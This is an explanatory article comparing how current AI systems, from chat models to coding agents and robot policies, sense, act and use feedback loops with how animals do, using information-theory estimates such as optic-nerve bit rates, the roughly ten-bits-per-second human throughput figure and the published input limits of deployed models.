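# How the senses, actions and internal feedback of current AI systems compare with those of animals

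## What exactly is being compared?

Animals continuously take in information from several senses at once, move many muscles together, and have nervous systems full of feedback loops, paths that carry activity from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Most AI systems in wide use in late 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, images or sound in small pieces and produces its output one piece at a time. Several neuroscientists, roboticists and philosophers think these systems can sense and do only a narrow range of things, and have few of the loops that tie an animal's behaviour to its body and surroundings. Judging that view requires some knowledge of how the systems work, and measures that apply to both animals and AI.

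### How a deployed language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. A fixed program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. For example, it might split "unbelievable" into un, believ and able (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Developers choose the vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens, before training starts, and it doesn't change after that. In Google's Gemini models, a text token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to the developer documentation page *Understand and count tokens*.

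*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* describes the next steps. Each token becomes a list of numbers, typically about four thousand. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets the numbers at one position draw on the numbers at others. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, so a page of prose takes several hundred forward passes.

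Liu writes the whole thing as a mathematical function, which in words comes to this:

all the tokens so far → a probability for each possible next token

Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the function computes, and ordinary use does not change them. The notation has no clock and no term for whatever the network was computing a moment ago, so in principle the same sequence always gives the same probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as memory-less functions for this reason. Anything that affects the next token must already be in the weights or in the sequence, and the sequence has a maximum length, the context window, which covers input and output together.

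Software also turns photographs and sound recordings into tokens, which enter the sequence next to the words. The term "language model" has therefore become loose, and van Duijn and colleagues use it for large networks that process images, computer code and tool commands as well as prose.

By itself, the model can only produce more tokens. To do anything else, it needs a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness. Suppose the model outputs a request, in an agreed format, to search the literature for a certain kind of ring in algebra. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the sequence, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers that the model "never runs anything on its own". *EPISTEME* (2026), a proposal for making coding agents more accountable, describes the division of labour this way: "The model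 decides; the harness acts." A model together with its harness is an agent.

Because of this division, what an AI system can sense and do depends on whether we describe the model or the whole system. The model alone only receives and produces a stream of tokens. The whole system also includes whatever that stream connects to, such as a web browser, a compiler or a robot arm. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement about how "narrow" AI is arises because people have different ones in mind.

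### The claim

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, includes a statement by Chiara Bartolozzi, who builds sensing systems for robots at the Italian Institute of Technology. She grants that large models perform impressively at tasks people associate with human intelligence, but thinks they still lack much of what a brain has, such as massive feedback toward the areas that first receive sensory signals, the variety of bodies and sensors found in nature, and "nested multiscale sensorimotor control loops". These loops are circuits from sensing to movement and back that run inside one another at different speeds.

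A second version comes from neuroscience and psychiatry. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, argue that AI developers should model internal states and drives as well as interactions with the outside world. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of that work, said in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* that current systems operate "without any persistent internal state that regulates how they behave over time".

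The claim has three parts. First, deployed AI systems sense only a few kinds of signal, usually in samples, while an animal senses many kinds all the time. Second, they act mostly by producing one token after another, while an animal drives many muscles at once. Third, they have few lasting internal loops, so little keeps circulating inside them and little survives the end of a session.

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, listed the same features in stronger terms: language models had no senses or bodies, were "almost entirely feedforward" (information runs one way, from input to output), and lacked persistent internal states. He was asking whether such models might be conscious, but the list is also relevant here. He was writing about text-only models, and noted that researchers were already connecting them to cameras and robot bodies. Gemini now accepts images,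 video and audio, so the claim has had to change from "no senses" to "narrow senses", which is a matter of degree that can be checked.

The part about loops covers three different things, which have to be checked separately. Bartolozzi describes feedback to sensory areas, which acts while an animal is still making out what is in front of it. Chalmers meant something more like memory. Kadambi and Iacoboni write mainly about how a body monitors its own tiredness, uncertainty and needs. A machine could easily have one of these without the others. For example, an agent that keeps a file of notes retains facts from one session to the next, but the file doesn't send signals back to the early layers that process an image, and it doesn't make the agent tired.

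Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) also argue that these differences hold AI back. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a later paper from the same workshop under the same title, they hold that AI struggles to deal with the physical world and that larger models of the present type are unlikely to fix this. One can accept that all the differences exist and still reject that conclusion.

### Bits, bandwidth and delay

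Engineers compare an eye and a camera on one scale by counting bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among eight equally likely options is 3 bits (log₂ 8 = 3), because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the chosen option. The first question narrows eight options to four, the second narrows four to two, and the third leaves one.

When some options are likelier than others, the average falls, since an expected outcome tells an observer little. Entropy is the name for that average:

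H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Suppose one of the eight options turns up half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally. The entropy is then about 2.4 bits, although there are still eight options. Claude Shannon developed the measure to find how many bits per letter a message needs on average, as *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) recounts. English shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-six equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits each, while letters in real English carry about 1.3, by an estimate in *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, because so much of a word is predictable from its beginning. Combined with Google's four characters to a token, that makes a token of ordinary English worth something like 5 bits. This is a rough figure, and it would be higher for a table of random numbers.

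Bandwidth is the most information a channel can carry, and throughput is the information that affects behaviour, both measured in bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), an article on devices that connect brains to computers, illustrates the difference with a typist. Pressing a different key changes the text, so it counts toward throughput. Pressing the same key a little harder, or blinking between keystrokes, does not change the text. A sensitive enough recording device would pick up all of this and have enormous bandwidth, but the amount of information relevant to the task would still be small.

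What counts also depends on the task. A harder press means nothing on a keyboard and a great deal on a piano.

It is easy to skew the comparison, even by accident, by setting one side's bandwidth against the other's throughput. Counting every light-sensitive cell in an eye against the few facts a chatbot uses from a photograph makes the animal look far ahead, while counting every pixel of a camera against the keys a typist presses makes the machine look far ahead. A fair comparison uses the same measure for both sides and, if that measure is throughput, takes the figures from comparable tasks.

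Neither rate measures latency, the delay between an input and the response to it. A van that carries a thousand 20-terabyte hard drives on a ten-hour journey moves more than four trillion bits per second on average, but the first bit arrives after ten hours. A doorbell carries only about one bit, whether or not somebody is there, but delivers it almost at once. The van is better for moving an archive but useless for finding out that a visitor is waiting, and adding more drives would increase its rate without shortening the delay.

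Animals and machines also differ in this trade-off, and a count of bits doesn't capture the difference. A chat model can take in a long document all at once but responds far too slowly to return a tennis serve. A system that waits to see the result of one action before correcting the next can make ten corrections per second if its latency is a tenth of a second, but only one every five seconds if its latency is five seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres between corrections in the first case and 100 metres in the second.

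### Loops inside, and loops through the world

That cycle of acting, sensing the result and correcting the next action is closed-loop control. The loop runs from the system through its surroundings and back through the senses. Other loops stay inside the network, and using the word "feedback" for both kinds causes confusion.

A walking fly has both kinds. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter on why AI research needs bodies, explains that circuits in the fly's nerve cord can generate the rhythm of walking without outside help. To recover on rough ground, though, the fly has to combine signals from its legs with its motor commands, so recovery depends on a loop that runs through legs and ground. Animals also join the two kinds. During an eye movement, as Jiang describes, a signal inside the brain carries information about the movement to the sensory circuits, so that perception can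 allow for it.

A standard language model has no loop within a forward pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which examines experimental models that send information through their layers repeatedly, notes that in a standard model information crosses the stack of layers exactly once. A software agent, however, clearly has a loop through the world. The model writes a program, the harness runs it and returns an error message, and the model writes a corrected version. The error message gives the model information from outside itself, as a stumble does for an animal.

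It is hard to classify the loop in which each new token joins the sequence and becomes input for the next pass. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) treats it as one form of recurrence, and Chalmers allowed that it is a limited one. It belongs with the internal loops, since nothing outside the computer has responded. It is an unusual one, though, because only a single token, chosen from a fixed list, returns from the last layer to the first. How far that can stand in for the feedback in a brain is disputed.

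Where a loop runs affects how fast it can go. An internal loop can run as fast as the hardware allows. A loop through the world has to wait for events such as a leg landing or a program finishing, and a faster network shortens only part of that wait.

It also bears on what counts as having a body. Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as an autonomous one "situated in feedback with an environment" through sensors and actuators, and they allow it to be simulated. A coding agent partly fits this definition, since it acts on a file system and receives the results. But the definition also requires a body with physical constraints and an identity that persists through time. A coding agent has no such body, and whether it has such an identity depends on how far one thinks its notes can provide one.

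### Which machines, and which animals

"Current AI" covers at least four kinds of system here, which differ a good deal in their senses, actions and feedback. Chat models take a message and return a reply, and they usually get feedback from the world through a person who reads the reply and writes back. Software agents, such as the coding agents studied in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), read files, run code and operate command-line tools, so they get much of their feedback without a person. Live voice models have to keep up with the pace of a conversation, and the full-duplex ones receive sound while they are producing it. Robot policies are networks that control a machine's movements. They include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion. Because these systems differ so much, a long delay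 in a chat model is no evidence about a robot policy, and we can infer little about a coding agent from a robot's clumsiness.

"Animals" is a broader category still, ranging from worms with a few hundred nerve cells to humans. A comparison with humans alone would be lopsided, because humans read and write, and text is what the models handle best. Most of the abilities being compared don't involve text. Zador and colleagues give the examples of insects that navigate turbulent air and octopuses that handle objects with eight flexible arms, which both require real-time control with noisy senses and no chance to start again.

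Small animals also help test whether the amount of information matters. A worm has few sensory cells and few muscles, and it receives far less information each second than a data centre can feed a model. If the worm can still do something that current AI systems cannot, the explanation must be timing or the kind of system it is, not a shortage of bits. If AI systems fall short only of monkeys and people, the quantity of information could still explain the difference.

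## How much do animals sense, and how much do they act on?

A human eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, while a fast typist puts out about ten. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate both figures from published measurements and suggest that the gap may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio of about 100 million to one compares the eye's bandwidth with the typist's throughput, two measures that a comparison with machines has to keep separate. Each figure is still useful on its own if we know how it was calculated.

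### From the eye to the optic nerve

The calculation starts with a single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells people use in daylight. A cone signals brightness as a voltage, which can range over about 100 millivolts. If the same light falls on it again and again, the voltage varies by about 1 millivolt, so the cone can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. A choice among 100 levels is 6.6 bits. The voltage can go through about 20 cycles per second, and a signal of that kind can take two independent values per cycle, or 40 per second:

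40 × log₂ 100 ≈ 270 bits per second

An eye has about 6 million cones, which gives 1.6 gigabits per second. It also has about 100 million rods for dim light, but Zheng and Meister leave them out because everyday vision relies almost entirely on cones.

The optic nerve has much less capacity than the cones. Other cells in the retina process the cones' signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the result to the brain through the optic nerve as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Each spike carries about 2 bits. Very strong stimuli can make ganglion cells fire 50 times per second on average, so the optic nerve can carry at most 1 million × 50 × 2 bits, or 100 megabits, per second.

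Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information the optic nerve carries in more ordinary conditions. They recorded from guinea pig retinas while projecting films that imitated eye movements, the animal's own motion and moving objects in natural scenes. The seven types of ganglion cell they studied averaged 3 to 10 spikes per second and 6 to 13 bits per second. From this they estimated that all of the roughly 100,000 fibres in a guinea pig's optic nerve together carry 875,000 bits per second. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, so it would carry around 10 megabits per second. That is a tenth of the ceiling that Zheng and Meister calculated, almost entirely because the firing rate is lower.

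The lower estimate has problems too. It adds up the cells as if each sent independent information, although neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, and it assumes that human cells behave like a guinea pig's. Results for single cells also depend heavily on the species and the stimulus. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists figures from 21 bits per second for one group of guinea pig cells to about 2 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. *The restless brain* estimates that 1 million bits per second leave the retina, but only 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

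Published figures for the optic nerve therefore differ by a factor of 100. For everyday vision, Koch and colleagues' figure of 10 megabits per second has the best support, because it comes from recordings with natural scenes. Dividing it by the typist's 10 bits per second gives a ratio of a million to one, a hundredth of the famous ratio.

### The other senses

The evidence for the other senses' figures is much weaker. Xie and Alanwar (2026) collect the commonly quoted estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* Most come from a table that the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann published in the 1980s, which gives 1 million bits per second for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. In the 1950s, Homer Jacobson had estimated about 8,000 for the ear, less than a tenth of Zimmermann's figure.

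Researchers have since measured single nerve fibres, but not whole senses. The auditory nerve has about 31,000 fibres, so Zimmermann's estimate works out to about 3 bits per second per fibre and Jacobson's to about 0.3. Neither rate is absurd, so we can't use the fibre count to choose between the estimates. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive units, and in each contact a single touch fibre conveys at most about one bit of information on the direction of a force or the curvature of a surface. Xie and Alanwar know of no modern total for touch. They consider the collected estimates accurate to about a factor of ten, and their only source for smell and taste is the old table.

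These estimates also cover only the traditional five senses. Animals have another, proprioception, which is the sense of body position. Sensors in the muscles, called spindles, respond to a muscle's length and how fast it is stretching, while sensors in the tendons respond to force. Together with the balance organs of the inner ear, they let a person stand upright in the dark or touch their nose with their eyes closed.

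Other sensors monitor the internal organs (interoception), tracking blood pressure, blood oxygen, and the stretching of the lungs, stomach and bladder. Many of these signals travel along the vagus nerve, in which roughly four in five fibres carry signals towards the brain. Few reach awareness. When someone stands up quickly, for example, pressure sensors in the arteries help to speed up the heart within a beat or two, and the person usually notices nothing. Kadambi and colleagues meant this kind of monitoring when they urged AI developers to model internal states. Interoception probably has a modest bit rate, since blood pressure and hunger change slowly, but an animal that lost it would soon die.

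### How a typist comes to ten bits per second

Behaviour is harder to measure in bits than a cone's voltage, because somebody has to decide which differences between movements count. If we track a person scratching a toe to the nearest micron instead of the nearest centimetre, the entropy goes up although the behaviour is the same. Zheng and Meister solve this by looking only at people who are doing a definite task, such as copying a manuscript, where only the choice of key counts. The throughput is then

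I = H(A) − H(A | C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions and H(A | C) is the entropy that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. Somebody holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so in that case H(A | C) is zero and the throughput is simply the entropy of the text.

An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and about one bit to a character of English, a little below the 1.3 bits given earlier:

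2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on the predictability of language, and they slow down drastically when they copy random letters. Treating each keystroke as a free choice among about 30 keys, which would give 5 bits per keystroke and 50 bits per second, therefore overstates their rate. The figure of 10 bits per second is for expert typists. According to The New York Times (2024), the typing data came from 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, which works out at about 4 bits per second.

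Other activities that Zheng and Meister reviewed fall in a similar range:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards (2018 world record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
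| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The two highest entries are high partly because they rest on generous assumptions. The speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. At one bit per character, the rate used for the typist, a lecture at 160 words per minute carries only 13 bits per second. The reading figure assumes that a reader takes in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Xie and Alanwar give the usual reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words per minute, which would be about 20 bits per second at the same rate per character.

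Some measurements are lower than ten bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a mouse. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated that deliberate control of attention and choice handles 3 to 4. Ten is therefore a round number for results that range from about 3 to about 40, a spread that hardly matters next to a factor of a million.

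Blindfolded cube solving is a good test of whether slow fingers cause the limit, because the solver first studies the cube and then turns it with eyes covered. A record holder in 2023 studied his cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in that time, or 12 bits per second, while his hands had very little to do. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister used results of this kind to answer critics who blame the fingers. This is a good answer for tasks like these, but it doesn't show that the body as a whole acts on only ten bits per second.

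### The outer brain and the inner brain

Zheng and Meister describe the gap as a difference between two ways of working. The "outer" brain deals directly with the senses and muscles, and handles a huge number of signals in parallel. The visual cortex, for instance, has about 10,000 modules, each analysing a small patch of the scene. The "inner" brain receives only the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and decides what to do next, handling one thing at a time. A party guest can hear five conversations but follow only one, and chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be less extreme if the brain ran a thousand trains of thought in parallel, even at ten bits per second each.

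Nobody knows why the inner brain is so serial. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely explanation. One realistic simulation of a decision-making circuit needed only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Zheng and Meister think evolution may be part of the answer, because the first brains probably steered an animal towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. They also suggest that many neurons may be used for switching between tasks. Making tea involves 45 subtasks, each of which requires the brain to pick out different information and connect it to different movements.

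They are cautious about the low figures for the inner brain because the experiments use simple tasks, and the same reason for caution applies to the ten bits. In a typical experiment, a mouse chooses between the same two stimuli over and over, or a monkey moves a lever in a few directions. The brain activity that researchers find can hardly be more complicated than the task.

### Muscles, reflexes and the objection to the figure

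Zheng and Meister place muscles in the outer brain, which has high information rates, yet they also say that human behaviour as a whole, including movement, runs at about ten bits per second. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in a 2025 Comment in Nature Neuroscience. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, they argue that the limit seems to fit deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", but that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

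The anatomy gives the objection some support. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about four-fifths of the neurons in the human brain, although parts of it also contribute to thinking. In their section on unconscious processing, Zheng and Meister estimate how much the brain *learns* from images that nobody consciously notices. In the experiment they use as an example, kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so their visual systems learned at most log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much information an animal uses to move its leg and catch itself when it stumbles.

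On the order of 100,000 motor neurons in the spinal cord and brainstem drive the human body's roughly 600 muscles (the exact count depends on how one divides them). A motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls form a motor unit, which may have about ten fibres in an eye muscle, which has to move precisely, and a thousand or more in the calf. *Flexible neural control of motor units* (Marshall, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) challenges the standard view that the brain sends one common command to all the motor units of a muscle, and that the units join in according to a fixed order. If the standard view is right, the hundreds of motor neurons that serve a muscle act as a single control, which sets how hard it pulls. If the brain can select units more flexibly, there are more controls than muscles. The number of motor neurons is therefore a poor measure of throughput until we know how many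 of them can vary independently.

We know more about timing. When a sudden push on the arm stretches a muscle, the muscle responds in stages. *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex* puts the start of the first response at 20 to 25 milliseconds after the stretch. Only circuits in the spinal cord can respond this fast, and they correct the stretched muscle mostly without accounting for the rest of the arm. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, describes a second response at about 50 to 100 milliseconds, which also involves the brain. It accounts for how the parts of the arm move one another, since a push on the forearm can disturb the shoulder as well as the elbow. Voluntary reactions begin only after 100 milliseconds.

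*Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* lists evidence that the second response, though fast, changes with the person's intentions, the goal of the task and even a decision that is still in progress. Somebody who intends to resist a push will react differently from somebody who intends to give way, before either has had time to decide anything about that particular push. Soteropoulos and Baker (2020), in *Long-latency Responses to a Mechanical Perturbation of the Index Finger*, found that the spinal cord also contributes to this later response, so the stages don't divide neatly between spine and brain. A slow decision such as "hold still" can thus set up many fast corrections in advance, which would explain how a ten-bit decision-maker can manage a body that has to react in a fiftieth of a second.

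Conscious awareness is a poor test of what the ten bits include. *The biological function of consciousness* describes an experiment in which two researchers used a hammer to hit points that lit up briefly along a line. If a light came on while their eyes were jumping from one place to another, they did not notice seeing it, but they hit it as quickly and accurately as the other lights. Where the hammer landed would still count towards throughput, because it determined whether they succeeded at the task.

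The measure does not count the work of carrying out an action. Jiang gives the example of a skilled cube solver, who may make only a few choices per second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves positioning the fingers, steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting for what the fingertips feel. None of this adds to the score, because it is all part of carrying out the same choice.

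### What a fair count of movement would include

Simply describing the body's posture gives a much larger number. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, takes 14 groups of joints, allows each one 10 positions, and samples them 10 times per second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The arithmetic is right, but the result is not a throughput, because the calculation assumes that every position is equally likely and every joint is independent. A knee that is bent now will still be bent a tenth of a second later, and a walker's two legs move in step. On the other hand, ten positions per joint is very coarse, and the company notes that the whole body has more than 200 degrees of freedom. The true figure could be well below 465 or above it.

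A fair count could apply Zheng and Meister's formula to a different task, such as walking across loose stones without falling. The actions, A, would be the forces that the muscles produce, and the context, C, would include every slip and wobble underfoot. The throughput would be the part of the muscle activity that an observer could predict from those disturbances. Random tremor and twitches that don't affect balance would not count, and muscles that always pull together would count as one.

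Even under modest assumptions, the figure then exceeds ten bits per second. If twenty muscle groups could each be set independently to one of two levels of force, five times per second, the total would be 100 bits per second. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are probably right about movement. Calling the figure "vastly higher" does not establish how far above ten it is.

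In comparisons with machines, ten bits per second can represent the rate of deliberate human choices, such as what to type or which card comes next. Using it as the output of the whole human body would make a robot look better than it is.

### Other animals

Zheng and Meister calculated the throughput of one movement in an insect. They used published recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn in the air as its surroundings rotated sideways. They compared the rotation with the fly's turning force and found a throughput of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in a fly's visual system, called H1, carries about a hundred times as much information about this kind of motion, so flies also seem to discard most of what they sense. But the recordings cover only one dimension of steering in a tethered fly. A free fly also has to control its height, speed and tilt, and may use its senses more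 efficiently when it does.

The low number is especially striking because flies see so quickly. To most people, a lamp that flashes more than about 60 times per second looks steady, but the eyes of some fast-flying flies can follow more than 200 flashes per second. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* mentions that male houseflies also have a region of the eye, the "lovespot", with receptors adapted to detect small, fast-moving targets. Fast vision lets a fly start correcting its course sooner, an advantage that a bit rate does not measure.

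Some animals have senses that humans lack. Pit vipers detect the infrared radiation of warm prey with organs on their faces. Weakly electric fish produce an electric field around their bodies and sense how nearby objects distort it, which lets them find their way in muddy water at night. A camera with an infrared sensor can easily match the range of a viper's heat sense. The fish's electric sense is harder to match because the fish creates the signal it senses, so its sensing and acting are parts of one process.

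The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is at the small end of the range. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has exactly 302 neurons and moves using 95 muscle cells along its body. It follows smells to food, backs away from a touch on the nose, seeks out temperatures at which it has previously fed, and learns to avoid bacteria that made it ill. Most of its neurons signal with gradually changing voltages rather than spikes, so the rule of 2 bits per spike doesn't apply to them. The worm can manage with so few neurons and muscle cells partly because its surroundings change slowly, so a late decision rarely matters.

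How much information a whole worm, fly or bird acts on is almost entirely unknown. Zheng and Meister asked researchers who study fly vision, a field that has used information theory for decades, but found no attempt to measure the throughput of a whole fly. They suspect that the animals with the highest throughput may be insects flying through turbulent air or birds darting between branches. Martin Wiener, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, made a similar suggestion to The New York Times, but also thought some species might get by on less information than humans do. Standard laboratory tasks make this hard to measure. A mouse that chooses between two options every few seconds cannot show more than a fraction of a bit per second, even if it acts on more in the wild. In The Transmitter, Zheng recommends designing tasks that let animals do as much as they can.

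## How much can language and vision models take in, and do they use it?

The input limits of deployed AI models are easier to find than those of animals, because developers have to tell customers what they can send. Limits on single images are now generous, but limits on video are still tight. Researchers have to test by experiment how much of the input affects a model's answer.

### What the models accept

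Each image token in Claude covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, current Claude models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens, and the system shrinks anything bigger. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit usually decides the final size. A square photograph, for example, can keep at most 1,932 pixels on each side, because 69 rows of 69 patches use 4,761 of the 4,784 tokens. Claude models older than version 4.7 are limited to 1,568 tokens, so newer ones keep about three times as many patches from a picture of a 4K screen.

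OpenAI uses slightly larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels. On its "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 2,500 patches, enough for a square image 1,600 pixels wide. The default setting normally keeps an image at its original size and accepts up to 30,000 patches, or about 31 million pixels. That is five times the number of cones in a human eye, although cones signal continuously and a pixel records a single moment.

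A single request can include hundreds of images (up to 600 for Claude and 1,500 for OpenAI's models), but the models receive only stills. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated image, and OpenAI accepts GIFs only if they aren't animated. To show these models movement through these interfaces, a developer has to split a video into stills and send them in order.

Gemini models accept video directly, but Google's software first converts it to stills, by default one frame per second. Each frame becomes 66 tokens, or 258 if the developer asks for more detail, and each second of sound adds 32. With time stamps and other data, a second of video comes to roughly 100 tokens at the lower setting, so a context window of a million tokens holds about three hours. At the higher setting, a second comes to roughly 300 tokens and the same window holds about one hour.

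Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame per second. Even walking is fast enough to cause trouble. A left step and a right step together take about a second, so frames a second apart may all show the same leg in front, as if the person were gliding. Developers can change the frame rate, but each extra frame uses more of the context window.

Google also reduces the sound to a single channel, at about 1,000 bits per second. That is an eighth of Jacobson's low estimate for the human ear and a hundredth of Zimmermann's, but still about 25 times the information rate of speech. Telephone systems need at least 4,750 bits per second to keep speech intelligible, according to figures that Xie and Alanwar collected. Animals locate sounds largely by comparing what their two ears hear, which a single channel doesn't allow.

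Several recent Gemini models can also process video in an "agentic" mode, where the model chooses what to inspect. It might read the transcript first, find the passage relevant to the question, and then load frames from that passage at a higher rate or resolution. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. It resembles how people look around, since what the model has already found determines where it looks next. But the video is a recording, so the model can go back to any moment it missed. A bird in flight can't do that, and neither can live models, which receive sound or camera images as events unfold.

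### One photograph and one second of sight

Take a photograph at the largest size Claude accepts for a widescreen picture. A screen normally stores each pixel as 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue:

2,576 × 1,449 pixels × 24 bits ≈ 90 million bits

Koch and colleagues estimate that the human optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second in everyday conditions, while Zheng and Meister estimate at most 100 million. At these rates, one photograph contains as many raw bits as an optic nerve carries in about one to nine seconds.

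The raw bit count overstates how much information the photograph holds, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Once we know that one patch of sky is blue, we learn very little from the next. In one test that Xie and Alanwar describe, PNG, a lossless file format, shrank a standard set of image patches to 58.5% of their original size, and a language model used as a compressor shrank them to 43.4%. At those rates, the photograph would compress to between 39 and 52 million bits. If we accept small losses that a viewer would hardly notice, an ordinary JPEG of a photograph this size takes very roughly a megabyte, or 8 million bits.

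Compression can go much further if a machine can make up the details. Researchers have rebuilt realistic pictures from a caption and a very coarse sketch, using 0.003 bits per pixel. At that rate, the whole photograph would take about 11,000 bits, but much of the rebuilt picture would be plausible but invented. How much information a picture contains therefore depends on which differences matter, as it does for movements.

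The optic-nerve figures are for the signal after the retina has compressed it, so it is better to compare them with the JPEG than with the raw pixels. By that comparison, one large photograph contains about as much data as a second of everyday sight.

We can't tell from the number of tokens how much of this a model keeps. A 28-by-28-pixel patch has 18,816 raw bits. The model represents it with about 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, which can hold about 64,000 bits, so the format could preserve every pixel. Whether it does depends on what the network learned to keep in training.

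The larger difference is that a person sees continuously all day, while a chat model that has been sent one picture receives nothing more until a user or a program sends the next. A continuous feed would soon fill the model's context window. At Gemini's lower setting, a 16-hour waking day comes to 5.8 million tokens, nearly six times what a million-token window holds. If the software sampled 60 frames per second, roughly the fastest flicker that most people can see, the images alone would fill the window in just over four minutes.

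The compute needed to process frames and the size of the context window limit how much video a model can take in. Better cameras wouldn't help, since an ordinary phone already films at 60 frames per second.

With text, though, models can be much faster than people. A million tokens of English is 600,000 to 800,000 words, which would take a person 42 to 56 hours to read without a break at the usual 238 words per minute. A model has the whole text available from the start, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel. If this takes a minute, the model reads about 3,000 times faster than the person. Yet at 5 bits per token, the text contains only about 5 million bits, as much as an optic nerve carries in half a second.

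### Senses without a channel

Most deployed general-purpose models receive some combination of text, pictures, video and sound. None of them has touch, smell, taste, a sense of body position, or signals from inside a body.

Engineers can fill some of these gaps by turning other signals into pictures or text. A thermal camera produces an image that a model can process like any other, and a smoke detector can send a line of text. Models can also use images from instruments that no animal carries. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 at locating body structures in three-dimensional medical scans, against 59.4 for a specialist model. So the range of signals AI systems can receive is not simply narrower than that of animals. But a line of text that gives one pressure reading is a poor substitute for the touch signals a skilled hand gets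 from thousands of places during every movement.

Research systems have added some of the missing senses. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) mentions ELLMER, which connected GPT-4 to a robot with vision and force sensing. The robot made coffee and drew on plates, but the system relied on a prepared knowledge base and hand-programmed control loops. In their essay on embodiment, Kadambi and colleagues describe another model, EmbodiedGPT, which maps camera images and signals about body position to actions. They suggest adding sensors for pressure, force and joint angle.

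Internal state is harder to supply, because adding a sensor is not enough. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body are a different kind of data, since an animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits to survive. A data centre also monitors temperature and power, but those readings normally go to the cooling system and the operators, and nothing in the model depends on them.

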